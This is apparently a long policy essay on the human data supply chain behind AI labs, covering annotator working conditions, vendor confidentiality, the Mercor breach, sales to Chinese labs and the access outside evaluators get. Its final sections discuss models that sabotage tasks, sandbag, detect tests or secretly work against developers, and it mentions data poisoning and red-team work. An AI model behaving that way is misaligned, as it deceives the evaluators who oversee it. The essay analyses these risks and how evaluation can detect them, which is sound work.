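Each of these reasons justifies withholding some facts but not others. Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, but they can know who will use the product. A lab that wants to hide its name can still tell annotators that the chatbot is for the general public in many countries and that some users are teenagers. Preventing fraud is a good reason to hide gold tasks, but a much weaker reason to refuse to tell a worker which rule they broke.

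Sometimes a lab has to hide a project's purpose from raters, at least for a while. If raters know that the lab wants its model to sound less judgemental, they may start to find judgement in responses they would otherwise consider neutral. Psychologists have the same problem in experiments, and they often withhold the purpose from participants and explain it afterwards. A lab could do the same at the end of a project.

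### What an annotator can't work out without the purpose

Withholding the client's name may affect label quality less than any of the other omissions. But an annotator who doesn't know the client can't look up that lab's published principles when an instruction is confusing, or decline to work for a company they object to.

Workers have a bigger problem when they don't know how the lab will use a label. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a case from March 2022. An employee of Sama, the outsourcing firm in Nairobi, was labelling text for OpenAI when she came to a story in which a character's consent to sex was ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw records no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

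The best label depends partly on what it is for. Suppose the annotator thinks there is a probability *p* that the passage counts as sexual violence under OpenAI's policy. Let *M* be the cost of missing a violent passage and *F* the cost of flagging an acceptable one. If she flags it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and if she doesn't, it is *p* × *M*. She should therefore flag the passage when

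*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a violent passage is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be for a filter that protects children, an annotator should flag any passage with more than a 10% chance of being violent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be in a study of how common violent material is, the threshold is 50%. An annotator who puts the chance at 30% should flag the passage for the filter but not for the study.

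An annotator who isn't told the purpose of the labels has to guess how sure to be before applying one. Two careful annotators who guess differently will disagree, and their disagreement may show up as carelessness in the vendor's statistics. A lab that can't reveal the purpose could ask annotators how sure they are and set the threshold itself.

Hidden scoring rules also give annotators more reason to guess what the client wants, which Munir and colleagues say workers in insecure jobs often do.

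These drawbacks are plausible, but nobody appears to have published a trial that measures them, for example by telling only half the annotators the purpose and comparing both groups' labels with experts' labels. DeepMind's Sparrow experiment compared specific rules with a general one, but it didn't test whether knowing the reason for a rule helps.

### A survey of 160 American data workers

The union AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed data workers from April to July 2025. They published the results on 30 September, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025). They tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through worker networks. The 160 respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

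The percentages may not be representative because people chose whether to respond, and those who had a grievance or knew the union had more reason to. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and self-selection adds an error that nobody can calculate. Some of the published figures also conflict. For example, the share of respondents working as independent contractors is 23% in one place and 19% in another. The survey is therefore better evidence that a problem exists at several vendors than of how common it is.

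14% of respondents said that the standards they had to meet to keep their job were completely clear. Half called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described almost no training, a 97% accuracy requirement, and written guidance that didn't cover the range of answers workers had to rate.

Just 15% of respondents considered their training highly effective. The publishers' headline figure, that 87% regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". About 46% said they received such tasks several times a week or more.

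The median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid them when there was no work. Someone who earns the median and waits eight unpaid hours a week makes about $11.75 an hour when the waiting is counted. More than half also said they weren't paid for qualifying tests.

About 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an unspecified violation of the community guidelines and got what looked like a template reply from support. A manager eventually restored access, and the worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account for no reason.

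Sixty-nine percent of respondents worked to an estimated time per task, and more than half of these said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% sometimes skipped or escalated tasks for lack of time. This makes escalations harder for a lab to interpret, because a worker may escalate a task either because the rule is unclear or because there was too little time.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that such conditions lead to "higher-risk AI systems". They may well be right, but they didn't examine any labels or test any models. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, rather than spend an hour researching it. A rater who checks Gemini's answer by asking Gemini may approve a mistake because Gemini repeats it.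 Nobody has published how often this happened or how it affected Google's data.

### OpenAI and Sama, 2021–2022

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages to label, some of which described sexual abuse, violence and self-harm in graphic detail. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool that detects toxic text, which later became part of ChatGPT. About three dozen workers did the labelling under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total.

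Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and reviewed hundreds of pages of company documents, including payslips. Sama disputed much of what he found:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and only in groups according to two workers | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

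The difference in workload matters for the quality of the labels as well as for the workers. A worker who labels 250 passages a shift has just over two minutes for each, compared with almost eight at Sama's figure. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, and most people need about four minutes to read that much once.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said this also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It had understood that workers could opt out without penalty, would have limited exposure to explicit material and could get one-to-one counselling. All four workers said the work had left them mentally scarred. If their accounts are right, OpenAI was relying on assurances that didn't match conditions in Nairobi.

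In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, and delivered a sample of 1,400. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that the original agreement hadn't mentioned illegal content and that, after the work had started, OpenAI sent further instructions that referred to some illegal categories. OpenAI said that it had never wanted images in the child sexual abuse category and that there had been a miscommunication. It said it hadn't opened the images in question, so it couldn't confirm what they showed.

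Neither company explained how the misunderstanding arose, but Sama said that its staff who dealt with OpenAI had failed to put the request through the proper checks. It dismissed those staff. Its East African team, which was close to the work, took its concerns to executives, and the company ended the pilot at once.

Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. It attributed this to the image request, but workers said managers had told them the reason was a TIME article about Sama's content moderation for Facebook. Three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both events could have contributed.

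The cancellation was both good and bad for the workers. The most junior earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Most workers moved to projects without that bonus, and some lost their jobs.

### Consent to harmful material

A warning that material may be upsetting is only part of informed consent. Workers also need to understand roughly what they will see, to be able to refuse without a serious loss, and to be able to stop if the material is worse than expected. Extra pay for unpleasant work is fair, but when it makes up almost 30% of a low income, as the $70 bonus at Sama did, many people can't afford to refuse.

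In April 2026, a doctoral student contracting for Outlier said they had been assured there would be no nudity or gore, but then had to transcribe pornographic audio, according to Eastern Eye. Other contractors described distressing images, and some said they had to tag people in social media profiles. A source familiar with Scale's operations replied that tasks don't involve private accounts and that contributors don't have to work with material that makes them uncomfortable.

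Scale had described its policy to the news agency AFP six months earlier, when some workers were suing it over traumatic content and other complaints. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), which carries the AFP report, the company says it always warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. The policy and the student's account can both be accurate, because a company with a sound general policy can still describe one project wrongly. Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale agreed to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that included psychological harm and unpaid time. The settlement doesn't establish whether the claims were true.

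The right to stop also depends on how the platform pays. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a project in which contractors had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. A contractor who stopped after an hour and a half because the conversation had become unbearable would earn nothing for that time.

Consent forms can have the same weakness. In the survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign one for sensitive content. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would be fired if they didn't sign. A Telus worker said opting out might leave no tasks at all, and a contractor on a Google project recalled having to ask a team lead for permission to leave an upsetting task. Of the respondents, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1% had a limit on their time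 with such content.

Red teaming looks for behaviour nobody expected, so even a well-meaning lab can't predict everything the model will produce. It should not promise that there will be no gore, but it can list the kinds of material that may come up, warn workers again when the project changes, and pay anyone who stops for the time they have already worked. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, suggested limiting these roles to between six months and a year, then moving people to other work at the same pay. Her proposal would remove much of the financial pressure that makes consent doubtful.

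### The dismissals at GlobalLogic and xAI

Annotators also often don't know how long their work will last. In August 2025, more than 200 people who rated and rewrote answers for Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). GlobalLogic and other staffing firms had hired these workers, many of whom had advanced degrees. Some were "super raters", a group that began working on Google's AI products in 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

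Many of the dismissed workers believed the companies were punishing them for complaining about pay and conditions. Goreja (2025) reports that others feared they had trained their own replacements. A Google spokesperson said GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not Alphabet, employed the workers, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025). That statement does not explain why they lost their jobs.

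The following month Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 of the annotators who helped train its chatbot Grok. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok* puts this at about a third of a team of 1,500. xAI explained the layoffs as a shift from generalists to specialists in fields such as medicine, finance and coding. It told the generalists by email on a Friday evening and promised to pay them until 30 November, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The annotators belonged to xAI's own team, so sudden dismissals also happen where the work isn't outsourced.

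Dismissals like these can also affect the people who stay. A GlobalLogic rater who thinks the company might have retaliated against someone has a reason to keep quiet about a faulty guideline, even without proof. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, her suspicion lowers her view of the company's benevolence and integrity. No published figures show whether raters reported fewer problems afterwards, so this effect, too, is plausible but unmeasured.

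The loss of knowledge is easier to estimate, at least roughly. Suppose a company dismisses a third of its annotators at random. If only one person remembers why the team settled on a certain reading of a rule, the chance of losing that knowledge is 33%. If three people remember, the chance that all of them go is about 4%. But xAI cut one category of worker, its generalists, so anything that only they knew was at much greater risk. A newly hired financial specialist may not know how the team had decided to treat jokes about religion.

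Companies lose some of this knowledge even when they dismiss no one. The median respondent in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had been with their employer for only a year, and one GlobalLogic worker had become skilled at checking a model's answers for accuracy and tone when the company switched her to unrelated tasks. Written records of difficult cases and the reasons for each ruling would help preserve this knowledge. xAI had promised its tutors about eleven more weeks of pay, and they could have written down much of what they knew in a few days of that time. A company worried about leaks may prefer to cut off access immediately, but then it has to collect workers' knowledge before it dismisses them.

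## Vendors that work for competing labs

Annotators may not know which lab they are working for, but the vendor's managers do, and managers at a large vendor work with several competing labs at once. The encyclopedia entry *Surge AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among its customers. Each of the five has to trust Surge not to help the other four with what it learns from that lab's work, even by accident.

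Vendors have good commercial reasons to work for competing labs. There are only a few large buyers, and losing one can be very damaging, as it was for Appen when Google left. Mercor, which supplies labs with expert annotators, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that 91% of it came from developers of large models, citing fundraising documents obtained by The Information. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. It can't easily turn away a large lab just because it already works for another.

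### What a vendor learns about its clients

Labs usually keep working with a data vendor instead of just buying a finished dataset. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes vendors that work with a lab during training so that each kind of data arrives when it is needed. These vendors can learn a lot about the model and the abilities the lab is trying to improve.

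A vendor can learn about a lab's plans from an order alone. If a lab wants 5,000 tax-law tasks by March, the vendor can guess what the next model is for and roughly when the lab will train it. The rubrics show what the lab considers a good answer.

Records of model failures are probably the most sensitive. Experts often write problems that a client's current model gets wrong, so a vendor might see that one lab's model fails a hypothetical 60% of the vendor's chemistry problems while a rival's fails 20%. In safety work, these records can include attacks that got past a model's safeguards.

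A vendor can use this knowledge without copying any files. Its sales staff would know to offer the first lab more chemistry problems, and its engineers would know which kinds of problems had helped the second lab.

### How vendors keep projects apart

A vendor can assign separate staff to each client and give them access only to that client's files. Banks and law firms that serve competitors use the same arrangement, called an information barrier. Contracts can forbid the vendor from reusing a client's material and give the client a right to inspect the vendor's security. Code names that hide a client's identity from annotators help less here, because project managers know which clients the names refer to.

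These barriers only work if the vendor knows who its people are. Five former Mercor employees told Forbes that, from November 2024, staff suspected that North Korean operatives were working for the company under stolen identities, in some cases on projects for American labs such as Anthropic. Mercor dismissed one of the first suspects, a trusted project manager, after its fraud-detection systems supported the suspicion. Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* also reports that the manager of Mercor's Anthropic account allegedly hired his brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Two sources said Anthropic didn't know about this. Mercor says it recovered the money and that no client lost any. Still, a lab can't judge how well a vendor's barriers work if it doesn't hear about problems on its own account.

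People also take what they know to their next job. In February 2026 Mercor offered employees of its rival micro1 signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). A non-disclosure agreement can stop a new recruit from bringing documents, but the recruit will still remember which projects went badly.

The strictest arrangement is exclusivity, in which the vendor promises not to sell a product to anyone else. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports that American labs may pay four or five times the normal price for an exclusive reinforcement-learning environment. The premium makes sense because a vendor can resell a finished environment at almost no cost. A vendor that expects to sell an environment to five labs for $1 million each will want about $5 million for exclusive rights, to make up for the four lost sales.

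Even when a lab buys exclusive rights to a product, the vendor keeps what it learned from building it. Suppose a vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint in which a model can practise making slides, and discovers that the rubric for grading them rewards clutter. Even if the vendor has promised not to sell the copy to anyone else, it will know to avoid that mistake when it builds a similar one for a competitor. Surge advertises this kind of experience, and its website offers environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

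### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta and kept a seat on Scale's board. Hovde writes that many people in the industry saw the investment as close to an acquisition. Until the investment, OpenAI, Google and xAI had been major partners of Scale.

*The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* (Buteau) cites a Reuters report of 13 June that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Reuters attributed this to rivals' fears that technical and strategic information would leak. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, but said it had started doing so before the deal, so its departure is weaker evidence that the stake drove customers away.

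Scale said it would remain an independent company and safeguard its customers' data. Access controls could largely protect the files, but they could do little about what Wang knew. He had spent years selling to Meta's competitors and presumably remembered roughly what they had bought. Nothing public indicates that he passed any of it on, but Google had no way to check.

Later that month, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept project documents for Meta, Google and xAI, including some marked confidential, in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Scale said it would investigate, and it switched off public sharing. A reporter could open the files, but that doesn't establish that a competitor had. Any competitor with the link could have done so without buying a stake in Scale.

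This can easily happen because thousands of freelancers, many of whom stay only a few weeks, need the same instructions, and sending a link is much quicker than managing an account for each of them. Surge had the same problem as Scale, and Inc. reported on its exposed safety guidelines the following month.

Labs that left Scale had other vendors to choose from. Surge's revenue had reportedly already passed $1 billion, compared with Scale's $870 million, according to *Feeding the machine*. A lab that moved to Surge left a vendor partly owned by one competitor, but its new vendor sells to several competitors.

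### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that developers use to connect their software to AI services. Companies that installed the tampered version gave the attackers access to their systems. Reports linked this *supply-chain attack* to a hacking group called TeamPCP. Such an attack can get around a vendor's information barrier, which controls what the vendor's own staff can open, because the intruder may enter through software that many teams share.

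Mercor said that it was one of thousands of companies affected, that it had moved promptly to contain the problem, and that outside specialists were investigating. Mint reports that Mercor's spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had accessed customers' or contractors' data.

On 30 March a second group of hackers, Lapsus$, made much larger claims. It said it had taken 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, allegedly including candidates' profiles, video interviews with experts, and source code. It published samples that referred to Slack messages and support tickets, along with two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the data was allegedly on sale for $1 million to any number of buyers. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day at the time, so if the files contained the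 contractors' work, a rival could have bought months of it for less than Mercor paid them in a day.

No outside party has established that the attackers obtained labs' training secrets. Kannegieter notes that it is unclear how much of the material was training data or labs' methods and how much was personal information about contractors. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says that the attack exposed what "may be" the industry's most closely guarded secrets, but the published samples don't confirm this. Extortion groups also have a reason to exaggerate what they hold.

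Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely after the data breach, two sources told WIRED (*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, 2026). OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the attackers had reached its proprietary training data. It said the breach had not affected its users' data, according to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*.

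Either choice is defensible. Pausing keeps new material away from a company that may not yet know how far the hackers got, though it can't recover what they already have. Continuing is reasonable if the vendor has fixed the vulnerability, which an outsider can't easily verify in the first week. A pause was also probably less disruptive for Meta than it would be for most labs, since Meta owned nearly half of another large vendor. Neither company has publicly explained its reasoning.

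Mercor's contractors on Meta projects couldn't log paid hours during the pause, and nobody gave them a direct explanation, according to the news site Claw Times. There appears to be no published report on whether Meta has since resumed work with Mercor.

Contractors also sued Mercor, including in a class action that The Next Web says covers more than 40,000 people. At least seven such suits were filed within about two weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*. One suit accuses Mercor of collecting background data, interview recordings, biometric information and records of computer activity, and passing them to its partners. The suits also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. Mercor called the claims speculative and said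 it would refute them in court.

In White v. Mercor, a separate Texas case, the plaintiffs say Mercor wrongly treats its experts as independent contractors even though it sets their rates, controls their hours and monitors their screens with a program called Insightful, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). If that is accurate, Mercor held detailed recordings of people's work that a thief could take along with its other data.

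As a group, the labs don't seem to have punished Mercor for long. Its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $1 billion shortly before the breach, and by June it was about $2 billion. Báo Mới's *Bộ 3 tỷ phú trẻ nhất thế giới* reports that investors put in $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the figure of a year earlier. The revenue figures don't show why labs kept spending. They may have concluded that little had leaked, or they may have had nowhere else to find so many specialists quickly.

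### Sales to Chinese labs

American vendors also sell to labs in China. In August 2026, Forbes put the combined yearly spending of China's six biggest AI labs on American data-labelling companies at around $500 million. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the estimate came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the estimate covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for reinforcement-learning environments.

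The figures for individual vendors add up to much less. Forbes put AfterQuery's recurring revenue from China at $50 million or more, and said Chinese customers accounted for about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue. At Mercor's June rate, 2% is about $40 million a year. The other $410 million would have to come from Surge, Turing and smaller vendors. That is possible, given Surge's size, but no published accounts confirm it.

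On 11 November, ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence varies by vendor, and the list doesn't establish that all nine sold training environments. ChinaTalk saw data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages that suggested purchases by an Alibaba employee, but didn't identify what the employee bought.

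According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs reportedly buy the same products that labs like OpenAI and Anthropic have bought, because they know these work. A faulty training environment wastes a lot of computing time, since the model has to attempt each task many times. One study that ChinaTalk cites found that these attempts took up more than 70% of the time in this stage of training. A lab that buys an environment after someone else has found the bugs avoids much of this waste.

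Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. According to Mercor's own published measurements, the share of tasks the model solved on its first attempt rose from 16.1% to 27.3% on a separate 480-task test. The improvement suggests why a lab would want to buy such tasks, but it doesn't show that Alibaba bought anything, because anyone can download the model.

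Some of the concern is about dangerous abilities. An environment for finding software flaws could help a model attack computers, and one for biology could help it design something harmful. Tencent reportedly asked vendors for data on cybersecurity, finance and self-improving AI systems, but ChinaTalk's investigation didn't establish that any of the reported sales covered cybersecurity or biology.

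Politicians and advocacy groups had already taken up the issue of US vendors selling data to Chinese AI companies. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, said that vendors must stop working for China if they want government contracts (King, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, 2026). That is awkward for Surge, which has worked with the US Air Force and Army and reportedly supplies Tencent. The Pentagon labelled Tencent a "Chinese military company" in 2025, a label Tencent disputes. In October the free-market group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy called for targeted restrictions on the sales, which currently face almost no limits (Townhall, *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China*, 2026).

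In early December the founders of two other vendors, micro1 and Scale, publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it had such customers but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue, and he denied that Mercor was helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, as Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

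Foody's figure and the 2% from Forbes could both be accurate, since sales may have fallen or total revenue may have grown between the second quarter and December. His critics aren't neutral, because they compete with Mercor for the same labs and Mercor had tried to hire away micro1's staff ten months earlier, but they could still be right.

The accusation could mean that Mercor sold Alibaba tasks it had written for the general market, which would raise a question of national policy but would not betray another client. It could also mean that Mercor sold work that OpenAI or Anthropic had paid for exclusively, which would be a serious breach of trust. The public evidence supports the first reading, and I have seen nothing that establishes the second. Even without a breach of contract, what vendors learn from one client can still benefit another.

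Vendors will probably keep selling to Chinese labs unless the law stops them. A training environment also loses value as models improve, which gives its owner a reason to sell it quickly and widely. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as clients. Palazzolo reports for The Information that Appen increasingly serves Chinese developers. American labs can reduce their risk by dropping a vendor, but this may push the vendor towards their competitors.

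### Other companies' secrets

Labs also receive confidential material from outside the AI industry. In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI, working with the vendor Handshake, had asked contractors to upload real work from their present or past jobs to measure AI agents against human professionals. OpenAI wanted the actual documents, spreadsheets or slides rather than summaries. Contractors were supposed to remove confidential and personal information first.

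That leaves the contractor to judge what is confidential. A consultant might take the client's name out of a spreadsheet but leave in the formula the client uses to set its prices, which is the part a competitor would want. The contractor also has an incentive to remove too little, because the lab is paying for the file and heavy editing makes it less realistic and so less useful. The former employer, which has the most to lose, doesn't know this is happening. If it finds out, it can sue the contractor for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and perhaps the lab too.

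OpenAI could reduce the risk by asking for proof of the owner's permission, or by having someone at the vendor review each file before it reaches the lab. A review helps much more with names and account numbers than with trade secrets, which a reviewer who has never worked in the industry may not recognise.

Labs want these files because imitations are often unconvincing. Foody told WIRED that labs were dissatisfied with tasks experts had made up, which didn't capture how messy a real company is. Labs also hire people for what they learned in previous jobs. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, companies don't want to hand over data that would let a lab automate much of their business, so labs hire contractors who know those companies' workflows. This is lawful in itself, because anyone may use their general skills in a new job. But a banker's skills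 are hard to separate from a bank's own methods, and the contractor again has to decide which is which.

By late 2026 intermediaries were also approaching companies directly. They offered between $350,000 and $1.8 million for copies of a company's internal emails, documents and messages, according to Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026), which summarises a November WIRED article. The company decides whether to sell, though its employees may have no say. When the bankrupt Spirit Airlines tried to sell its digital records, including 500 million internal messages, the flight attendants' union objected that they contained its members' private information, and the sale is on hold.

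Foody says Mercor has personal data removed from such material before receiving it, and that buyers can verify this. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, doubts that anonymising is enough, because people mention medical appointments and family problems in ordinary messages in ways no template covers.

### Assessing ARI's white paper

In her September 2025 ARI white paper, written after Meta's investment in Scale and before the breach at Mercor, Hovde treats vendors as a matter of national security. She warns that foreign investors might gain access to American datasets and labs' methods by investing in vendors. A vendor controlled by a rival government might *poison* training data by adding false material that makes a model misbehave, or withhold data that American labs depend on. Foreign vendors might also come to dominate the world market.

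She mainly recommends screening investors. Foreign buyers of stakes in sensitive vendors would have to notify CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would watch for vendors that were controlled by foreign competitors and taking a large role in American AI. She doesn't want to exclude foreign vendors in general, because labs need varied data and an Indian vendor that depends on American customers is more likely to listen to them about security.

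Hovde's central observation, that vendors learn labs' methods, has held up well. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor for that reason. Her remedies fit later events less well. CFIUS reviews foreign investment, so it would have had no role in an American company's purchase of 49% of Scale. The attackers reached Mercor through a piece of software, and Chinese labs obtained data by buying it. Hovde anticipated the sales to Chinese labs and suggested that some datasets might contain know-how that export controls already cover. But she noted that much of this trade lies outside the bureau's authority, and she mainly proposed that the bureau get to know the vendors and study whether it needs new controls.

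The paper also documents no case in which a vendor poisoned a lab's data or a foreign investor extracted a lab's secrets. It relies mostly on press reports and vendors' websites. These risks are plausible and worth preparing for, but the paper offers no way to estimate how likely they are.

### What separation does to safety lessons

Labs have good reasons to want tighter barriers between a vendor's clients, but these barriers also stop useful warnings. Suppose annotators on one lab's project discover that its guidelines reward responses that give an American suicide hotline number to users in other countries, and their vendor has two other clients whose guidelines may have the same gap. The vendor can't warn those clients because the flaw is in a confidential document, and if the barrier works, the teams on their projects won't hear about it either. A similar problem affects companies that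 test models, one of which worked for four labs in 2026.

I suspect that separating a vendor's work for different clients stops a larger share of safety lessons than of trade secrets, though nobody has measured either. An engineer who has fixed a bug in one client's training environment will avoid it in the next client's without telling anyone. But a safety warning is useful only if somebody passes it to the people who can act on it, which the contract forbids.

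Labs could add an exception to their contracts that lets a vendor describe a hazard to others if it leaves out the client's name, prompts and results. For example, a warning to check that crisis guidance works outside the United States would help any lab and reveal almost nothing about the one where the problem arose. Crews from competing airlines already report hazards to a program run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports.

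Anonymity is harder to preserve with so few labs. If a vendor has three clients and they know about one another, the two that receive a warning can each narrow the source down to two labs. The vendor could hide the source better by combining several warnings and sending them to all three clients at once, or by giving the warnings to an independent body that collects them from many vendors.

Sharing information about attacks requires more care than sharing gaps in guidelines. Learning how someone got past one model's safeguards would help a rival lab protect its own model, but the rival's staff would also know how to attack the first one. Security researchers usually give the affected company time to fix a flaw before they tell anyone else, and vendors could do the same.

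Labs would probably have to propose such an exception, because a vendor that offered to share lessons between clients would risk seeming unable to keep secrets.

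## What outside evaluators may see, test and publish

Outside evaluators work under much the same secrecy as vendors, but part of their job is to tell people outside the lab what they found. They also need far more information than annotators, who can usually judge an answer from the answer itself and the relevant rule. Evaluators have to judge claims about a whole system, such as "this model won't help a novice make a biological weapon" or "this model doesn't secretly work against its developer". Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence for such a claim if the evaluator doesn't know which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on, or whether it had detected the test.

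Labs have reasons to hold this information back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Evaluators also tend to work with several labs. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried in October 2026 that evaluators inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time. Having an observer in the room might well protect trade secrets, but it would probably make engineers less frank about botched safety tests.

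A lab may limit what evaluators see or publish to protect its secrets or to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the way a lab rewards a model in training may be both a valuable secret and the reason the model cheats.

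### The conditions that decide what a test can show

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more work to draw out the models' abilities would have produced higher scores.

Time matters even more for rare behaviour. If a model sabotages one task in 1,000, an evaluator with time for 500 runs has a 39% chance of seeing this at least once, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. If the evaluator sees no sabotage in 500 runs, they can say with 95% confidence only that the model sabotages less than about 0.6% of tasks. That could still mean thousands of cases a day once millions of people use the model.

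Evaluators also need the right version of a model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reports that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints of o3 (copies saved partway through training) and the final candidates for launch. An early checkpoint gives evaluators more time, but the lab may change the model's behaviour afterwards. The final candidate is closer to what users will get, but it tends to arrive shortly before launch, when a bad result is most inconvenient for the lab.

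Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model can miss the danger altogether. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that a lab's staff often use a model long before the public does, so it can cause harm inside the company first. The risk also depends on how the lab monitors the model and responds to trouble, which no test of the model can reveal.

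Testing a model with its safeguards on shows evaluators roughly what an attacker could get from the product, while testing with them off shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. OpenAI let organisations testing for cyber and biological risks try models both ways. Testing without safeguards requires a secure environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Irregular tests that lacked one.

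Several of OpenAI's evaluators could also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This helps them detect *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. If a model gets a chemistry question wrong, an evaluator can't tell from the answer alone whether the model lacked the knowledge or hid it.

A lab's documents are sometimes more useful to outside evaluators than access to its model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it with further training. Few outside organisations could afford to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI gave assessors its methods and results to review over several weeks. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so outsiders can judge its reasons. However, the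 assessors still relied on experiments that OpenAI had run.

### Contracts and the right to publish

OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Evaluators may use their findings only for non-commercial purposes, and the excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI to approve publication. A finding approved for publication after a launch can't influence the decision to launch.

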